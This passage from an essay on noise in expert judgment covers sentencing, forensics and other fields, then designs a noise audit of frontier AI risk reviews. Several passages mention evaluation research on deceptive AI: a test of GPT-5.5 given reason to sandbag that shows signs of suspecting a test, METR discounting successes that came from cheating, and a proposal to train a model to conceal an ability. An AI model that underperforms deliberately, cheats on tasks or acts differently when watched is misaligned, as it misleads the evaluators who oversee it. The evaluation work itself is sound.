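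The worked example shows why ranking cases can help. C's scores are on average 12 points higher than A's, but A, B and C all rank the four cases in the same order, so they would agree perfectly if they only had to rank them. The drawback is that a ranking can't show whether any of the cases is above 60, so it is little use where an organisation has to apply a fixed standard.

An organisation can publish a few reference cases, which are worked cases with agreed scores, for assessors to compare new cases with. Suppose it sets the first case at 40 and the fourth at 70. On average, A scored these two cases 4 points below the reference scores, B 2 points below and C 6 points above. If each assessor corrects their other scores by that amount, the noise on the remaining two cases falls from 6.5 points to 4.3. The correction removes much of the level noise but leaves the pattern noise. It also makes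 every assessor depend on the reference scores, so if those are 10 points too low, everyone's scores will move down too.

Neither this arithmetic nor the figures Sibony claimed in an interview show how much a better scale would help in practice. A shared scale helps only if it settles the point on which people differ. The psychiatrists who rated AI responses had practised with a shared scale and still applied different standards.

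Organisations can also ask assessors to score separate parts of a case before giving an overall verdict, then combine the scores with fixed weights. This mainly targets pattern noise that arises when assessors weigh the same facts differently. The 1981 sentencing experiment gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Disagreement between judges accounted for 55 points of variance, and between 15 and 23 of those points came from differences in how they weighed six facts. Fixed weights for those facts would therefore have cut noise from 4.3 years to between 3.3 and 3.7, even if every judge had stayed as harsh or lenient overall as before.

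Each part of a score still needs judgment. Security analysts, for example, answered the same CVSS questions differently. Fixed weights also can't account for a combination of facts that nobody foresaw.

### Controlling the order of information

In sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and forms an opinion of it before seeing the suspect's sample. *Biased and Biasing* connects this procedure with the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield after the Madrid bombing. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. An examiner who has seen the suspect's clean print may then see matching details in the smudged one from the scene. Partly in response to that finding, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the crime-scene print to the suspect's.

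*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert. Experts start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Unlike a rule that withholds information, this order only delays relevant facts.

Giving professionals information in a better order could reduce both the bias and the noise that misleading case information causes. The evidence for the size of this benefit is much weaker than the reasoning for expecting one. Dror's experiments don't measure it, because they didn't compare one order of information with another.

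The large FBI fingerprint tests suggest a limit to sequential unmasking. Examiners judged the crime-scene print before they saw the clean one and heard nothing about the case, yet they still often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. The method might remove the extra disagreement that case information causes in everyday work, but it probably wouldn't reduce this inconsistency. A direct test would randomly assign examiners to see the same material in different orders, then compare their errors and their agreement. Sequential unmasking also requires someone other than the examiner to hold the file and release it in stages, which is hard for a small laboratory.

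### Sentencing councils

Some American federal judges tried to reduce disagreement by consulting each other before sentencing. In a typical sentencing council, three judges read the same presentence reports, then met to present their recommendations and explain their reasons. The judge responsible for the case still chose the sentence alone. The practice began in Detroit and spread to Brooklyn in 1962 and Chicago in 1963.

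A council might pull an unusual sentence towards the others immediately, or bring the judges' thinking together over the years. Partridge and Eldridge could look for the long-term effect in their 1974 experiment because the ten Brooklyn judges who took part all had at least two years' experience of councils. Sentencing alone, these judges gave the union official sentences ranging from 5 to 15 years, and gave the bank robber in Case 2 the same range. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that councils might be educational, but that nobody should count a common approach among their major benefits. They did not simulate the meetings, so they couldn't measure the immediate effect, but they presumed that real sentences in Brooklyn were closer together than those in the experiment.

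Diamond and Zeisel measured how much councils reduce disparity in *Sentencing Councils* (1975), using the different sentences that council judges in Chicago and Brooklyn recommended for the same defendant. Both councils removed about 10 percent of the disparity in the cases they heard, as judges changed their minds between the discussion and the sentence. If their measure behaves like a standard deviation, a judge would need to move only about a tenth of the way towards the colleagues' average to produce that reduction. One proposal was to make the judge impose the median recommendation. With three independent recommendations, that would cut noise by about a third, but the judge would no longer control the sentence.

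The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) found that councils did not consistently reduce disparity. The study compared sentences before and after councils began in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn, and used Philadelphia, which had no council, as a check on general trends. It divided the sentences into 30 categories by court, crime and type of sentence. Disparity rose in eight categories, fell in seven and did not change in 15. In Brooklyn it rose in six of 12 categories and fell in none, while in Chicago it fell in four of nine and rose in one.

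The researchers suspected that how judges ran the meetings mattered. Brooklyn's judges dealt with many cases quickly while colleagues waited in line, and showed little concern if they did not agree. They may have learned how much they differed without feeling any need to resolve the disagreement. Chicago's judges cared more about consensus. The researchers acknowledged that three courts were too few to establish this explanation.

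The two results for Brooklyn are compatible. Diamond and Zeisel compared opinions about the same defendant, which is the better test of a meeting's effect. The Federal Judicial Center compared different defendants over more than a decade, during which the judges and their cases changed, and those changes could easily have hidden a 10 percent gain. Neither study gives much reason to expect that talking alone will bring judges into agreement.

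### Shared mistakes

Reducing noise can leave a shared mistake uncorrected. Kahneman replied, in the same McKinsey interview, that reducing noise will almost certainly reduce bias too. People tend to jump to a conclusion on little information and then look for support for it, and he thinks that dividing a problem into parts interrupts this habit. Separate scoring and sequential unmasking could plausibly reduce bias in this way, because both change how people reach a judgment. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because it leaves the average error unchanged.

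Lower noise makes bias easier to detect if the right answers eventually become known. An organisation with noise of 6 points needs about 36 cases with known answers to detect an average error of 2 points with reasonable confidence, while one with noise of 3 points needs about nine. If the right answers never become known, lower noise only makes biased judgments look more reliable.

Training everyone in the same method can also weaken panels. The assessors whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 had 5.0 points of individual error and 3.3 points of shared error. Suppose training cuts the individual part to 3 points but raises the shared part to 4, because everyone now misses the same things. A single assessor's typical error falls from 6 points to 5, so an organisation that uses one assessor per case is better off. The error of a four-person panel rises slightly, from 4.1 to 4.3, even though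 its members now agree much more.

A fixed formula repeats any bias it has in every case. Sibony calls this a very serious issue, but thinks people should correct biased algorithms rather than reject all algorithms.

### Disagreement about values

Professionals can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Hofer and colleagues identify judges' different philosophies of punishment as the main source of unwarranted disparity before the sentencing guidelines. A judge who wants to deter others and a judge who wants to rehabilitate the offender may both be reasoning well. An average of their sentences might reflect neither outlook, and the same is true of an average of the psychiatrists' ratings.

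Kahneman and his co-authors reply that they object only to *unwanted* variation, so the dispute becomes who decides what is unwanted. Sibony also asks why leaders who expect others to agree with them don't try more often to agree with others.

Even if each judge's view is defensible, a defendant who appears before one judge does not benefit from the variety of opinion among the others. A panel can use that variety, because its members hear each other's reasons and can publish a dissent. Where the disagreement is about values, an organisation can also settle it openly by adopting a policy, and record dissenting views in case the policy turns out badly.

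### Ignoring relevant facts

Rules can also produce agreement by leaving out facts that ought to count. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* examines the claim, named after the US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun, that uniform sentencing is bound to be less fair to individuals. It finds that under plausible conditions, guidelines greatly reduce variance, and that this reduction may often outweigh the bias they add.

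If a sentencing rule ignores a fact about the offender that should raise or lower the sentence by a year, it adds a squared error of 1. If the rule also reduces noise from three years to two, it removes 9 − 4 = 5, so total squared error falls by 4.

This calculation assumes that there is a right sentence for each offender, which many judges would dispute. It also treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. Noise harms defendants at random, but a rule that ignores a relevant fact, such as an offender's care for a disabled child, is too harsh on the same kind of person every time. Letting assessors depart from the rule if they give written reasons would protect some of those people but bring back some of the noise.

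## A noise audit of frontier AI reviews: design and expected spread

Nobody can tell which of these remedies reviewers of frontier AI models need until somebody measures how far the reviewers disagree. No public study appears to have measured this by giving several independent reviewers the same evidence about one model. A good audit would have two parts. In the first, everyone would read the same file, so any spread would come from judgment. In the second, each team would gather its own evidence, so the spread would also include the effect of choices made before judgment. Such choices added a great deal to the spread at the ammonia plant.

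### Part one: everyone reads the same files

The organisers would prepare a file on each model containing its test results, a selection of transcripts, a description of the safeguards and the exact wording of the capability threshold. They would then freeze the file so that no reviewer could ask the developer for more, and each reviewer would work alone.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report, is the closest public example. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. But they were a single team, and the report they read already contained Anthropic's conclusions. An audit could measure the effect of seeing the developer's conclusion first by deleting it from half of each reviewer's files, with a different half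 for different reviewers. If reviewers agreed more closely on the files that kept the conclusion, some of their agreement would be due to the developer's conclusion.

The organisers should also alter some files. They could raise a model's score on one cyberattack test, leave everything else unchanged, and see which reviewers change their verdict. A developer could train a copy of a model to conceal an ability. The organisers would know the right answer for the file on that copy, so they could measure bias as well as noise.

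Developers would have to supply most of the material, though government institutes also hold results from their own tests. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a risk assessment that METR ran in 2026, so there is a precedent for rivals taking part in the same exercise. Files on older models would be the easiest to share, but experts would recognise the models and know that no disaster had followed. Unreleased models avoid this problem, but their files would probably be the hardest to get. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

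### Part two: each team gathers its own evidence

In the second part, every team would get the same model version, threshold, deadline and budget, and would choose its own tests, tools and scoring rules.

The budget has to be the same because it can change the result by itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI let models process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million in a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. The same document illustrates the scoring problem with METR's tests of GPT-5.4, which pointed to a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but only about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

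Teams also need to know what kind of claim they are testing. OpenAI distinguishes between claims about the most a model can do with the best set-up, how models compare in a fair test, and how strong a model's safeguards are. Teams that test different claims will probably report different scores, even if no team has made a mistake.

Afterwards, the organisers could give each team's evidence to the other teams as a new frozen file. If teams reach different verdicts on their own evidence but the same verdict on one another's, the disagreement came from the testing. If differences in testing and differences in judgement are independent, their variances add when the estimates are expressed as logarithms. Suppose two reviewers' risk estimates typically differ by a factor of 4 on a shared file and by a factor of 10 when each team does its own testing. The testing alone then accounts for a typical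 difference of about a factor of 6.

### What each reviewer writes down

Each reviewer should give a probability for a specified harm over a specified period, such as the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe within a year of release. METR and Anthropic both called risks "very low" without saying how low. If reviewers also choose a risk level from a list, each level needs a numerical range.

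Reviewers should also say whether the model has reached the threshold and estimate the probability that it has. Yes-or-no answers alone carry little information. If ten reviewers all said no, as many as a quarter of all qualified reviewers might still say yes, and two reviewers picked at random would then disagree 38 percent of the time. Probabilities would show whether the reviewers who said no thought the chance was 1 percent or 45 percent.

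*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for developers who publish chemical and biological tests of their models. Developers who follow it state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. Reviewers in an audit could also state this before opening a file. The organisers could then tell whether two reviewers disagreed about the evidence or about the threshold.

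A reviewer may also think that a claim is true but that the developer hasn't supported it, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rates the adequacy of the information separately. An audit that collected only verdicts would miss this kind of disagreement.

### How many reviewers and files

Ten reviewers and eight files would be a reasonable size, though the result would still be rough. With n reviewers judging one file, the estimate of noise has a relative standard error of about

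1 / √(2(n − 1))

which is 24 percent for ten people. If ten reviewers typically differed by a factor of 4, the figure for everyone qualified to do the work could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 13. Twenty reviewers would bring the standard error down to 16 percent, and it would take 37 to halve it.

Adding files barely improves the estimate of level noise, because each reviewer has only one average level of harshness. It does improve the estimate of pattern noise, which would be accurate to within about 9 percent with ten reviewers and eight files. At least half the files should be close to the threshold, where reviewers are most likely to disagree.

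It may be hard to recruit even ten reviewers. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers. If a file takes three days to read and judge, ten reviewers who each judge eight files and repeat two of them need 300 working days. Shorter files would take less time, but reviewers might fill the gaps with different assumptions, as judges may have done when given seven facts per offender. The organisers should also limit the number of reviewers from any one organisation, because colleagues share methods and may agree more than strangers would.

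### The hidden repeat

Whole risk reports are too memorable to show reviewers twice. A short file on a single set of tests would work better. Reviewers would see it again among new files six to eight weeks later, with the model's name changed and the tests in a new order. The organisers should then ask whether anyone recognised it. If ten reviewers each judge two files twice, the organisers can use the twenty pairs of answers to estimate occasion noise to within about 16 percent.

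A longer interval would help reviewers forget, but opinions about AI can change quickly for good reasons. METR spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An audit shouldn't count this kind of learning as noise. If news during the interval makes all reviewers more worried, the organisers can subtract the average change, but they can't correct for news that affected only some reviewers.

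### Confidential evidence

METR's research on that question shows how much a developer may want to keep private. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

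This is less of an obstacle for a noise audit than for a review, because readers can see the spread from the reviewers' anonymous answers without seeing the evidence behind them. The developer could agree in advance not to withhold any answers, though it could still remove details from the descriptions of the files. Outsiders still couldn't check whether the files were fair, which is also a weakness of the insurance company's audit. Publishing one invented file in full would help a little.

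In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to handle sensitive material, such as letting a few members of the audit team read it on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want an "auditor of auditors" like the body that oversees company accountants in the United States. This body would be well placed to run a noise audit because it could hold the files, hide the repeats and keep the reviewers' names. They also suggest AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share, which would work in a noise audit only if every reviewer got the same summary.

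### Predictions before the results

Before seeing any results, executives and regulators should write down how far they expect two reviewers' probabilities to differ and how often two reviewers will disagree about a threshold. The insurance executives expected a difference of about 10 percent, and the audit found 55 percent. Without the earlier guess, some of them might have said they had known all along. Executives and regulators should also write down how much disagreement they would accept, because it is easy to raise the limit after a bad result.

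### Disagreement in other fields, side by side

The figures below are the most comparable ones from other professions. Each gap has been converted to a ratio, the larger of two assessors' answers divided by the smaller.

| Assessors | What they shared | Typical gap between two |
|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters | The whole file | 1.5 times |
| Federal judges, 1981 | A short invented case | 1.7 times |
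| Underwriters | The whole file | 1.8 times |
| Nuclear analysts | The scenario but not the method | 3 to 9 times |
| Chemical engineers, pipes | Agreed facts about the plant | 4 times |
| Chemical engineers, tanks and unloading arms | Agreed facts about the plant | 16 times |
| Chemical engineers, pipes, first estimates | A site visit and documents | 22 times |

The judges' figure is rough because it compares a gap in years with the average sentence across all cases. The nuclear figure is converted from the spread of the whole group, assuming that the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve.

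Several well-known results don't belong in this table. Two fingerprint examiners disagreed about 20 percent of the time on whether to exclude prints from different fingers, and 46 percent of the possible pairs among the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed disagreed at first. Neither rate can be applied to another set of cases, because it depends on how many cases are borderline. The psychiatrists' low ICCs depend on how varied the AI responses were. Court records are limited because they mostly reveal differences in average harshness.

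The underwriters' task is the closest in form to part one, but most underwriters have a good idea of the normal range of prices. A reviewer who estimates the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened has a task more like estimating how often a tank will rupture. The chemical and nuclear exercises are therefore the best guide, though some of the engineers' disagreement came from confusions that a carefully written case file would prevent.

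A reasonable guess from these figures is that two reviewers' risk estimates for the same file would typically differ by a factor of about 4, with a plausible range of 2 to 10. If each team gathered its own evidence, the typical factor might be about 10, with a plausible range of 4 to 30. These estimates are inferred from other fields, and the first real audit could easily prove them wrong.

### Why AI reviews might spread more, or less

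Reviewers of AI models get almost no feedback on their estimates, whereas an underwriter eventually sees some claims.

The methods are also new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Even METR's well-known time horizon measure can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Reviewers might differ on how much to worry about the upper end of that interval.

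Reviewers can also read the same result in opposite ways. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by making high scores seem likely to block its release. OpenAI reports that the model answered correctly anyway, but 52 percent of its reasoning records showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. A reviewer could find the correct answers reassuring or decide that they prove little because the model may have suspected a test.

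Undefined thresholds add further disagreement. If two reviewers typically differ by a factor of 4 about the risk and by another factor of 4 about where the policy sets the threshold, the combined effect is the same as if they differed by a factor of 7 about the risk alone. The disagreement over thresholds may shrink as policies improve. thezvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones in August 2026. It probably also varies by subject. McCaslin and colleagues think there is more consensus on thresholds for chemical and biological risks than for many others, so reviewers may disagree less there than on automated research.

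Other conditions would reduce the spread of reviewers' answers, though not necessarily their error. The community is small, and one paper by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and Epoch AI. Many reviewers use the same tests, and OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. Reviewers also usually read the developer's case before forming a view.

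### The chance that two reviewers disagree

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards when the chance of a catastrophe within a year exceeds one in a thousand. The table gives the probability that two independent reviewers' estimates fall on opposite sides of that line, depending on how far the line is from the median estimate. The calculation assumes that the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve.

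| Typical gap between two reviewers | 100 times below the line | 10 times below | 3 times below | On the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0% | 0% | 7% | 50% |
| 4 times (same file) | 0% | 6% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 times (own evidence) | 2% | 23% | 42% | 50% |
| 30 times | 12% | 35% | 46% | 50% |

For a model far below the threshold, even quite noisy reviewers would nearly always agree, which fits METR's agreement with Anthropic's first three verdicts. For a model at a third of the threshold, the central guesses imply that two reviewers would disagree 30 to 42 percent of the time.

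A real case close to a threshold arose in 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

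METR's staff didn't fully agree either. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR added that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The benchmark part of the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the October findings as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed".

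These statements concern different months and partly different evidence, so they don't measure noise cleanly. They do show that reviewers agreed about the risk but differed about the threshold. With a typical speed-up estimate of 1.97, a rule that took effect at 2 would split independent reviewers almost evenly if their estimates varied by even a factor of 1.3.

### Relying on one reviewer

A regulator who commissions one review can't tell from it what the typical reviewer would have said or how much reviewers differ. Suppose the review's estimate is a factor of 3 below the line, and the regulator knows nothing else about the model. If reviewers typically differ by a factor of 4, there is about a 26 percent chance that a second reviewer would put the risk above the line. If they typically differ by a factor of 10, the chance is about 35 percent.

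The risk is greater if the developer chooses the reviewer. Take a model that the typical reviewer would put above the line by a factor of 3, and suppose again that reviewers differ by a factor of 4. Any single reviewer has a 19 percent chance of clearing it. A developer that quietly consulted three reviewers and published only the most favourable review would get clearance 46 percent of the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one reason to be lenient, but a developer could still choose the unpaid reviewer who was naturally the most lenient.

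If the same reviewer assesses every model, any consistent bias is hard to detect. A reviewer who is three times more optimistic than average makes the policy's real threshold three times higher than the written one for every release, and nobody can tell without a second set of verdicts to compare. Changing reviewers would eventually reveal the leniency, but each model's safeguards would then depend partly on who reviewed it.

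A policy could limit the damage by requiring a second independent review whenever the first estimate falls within a factor of 10 of the line. If reviewers differ by a factor of 4 and the first estimate is 10 times below the line, there is a 9 percent chance that the second reviewer would put the risk above it. If they differ by a factor of 10, that chance is 21 percent and the policy would need a wider margin, but regulators have to guess how wide until somebody runs the audit.
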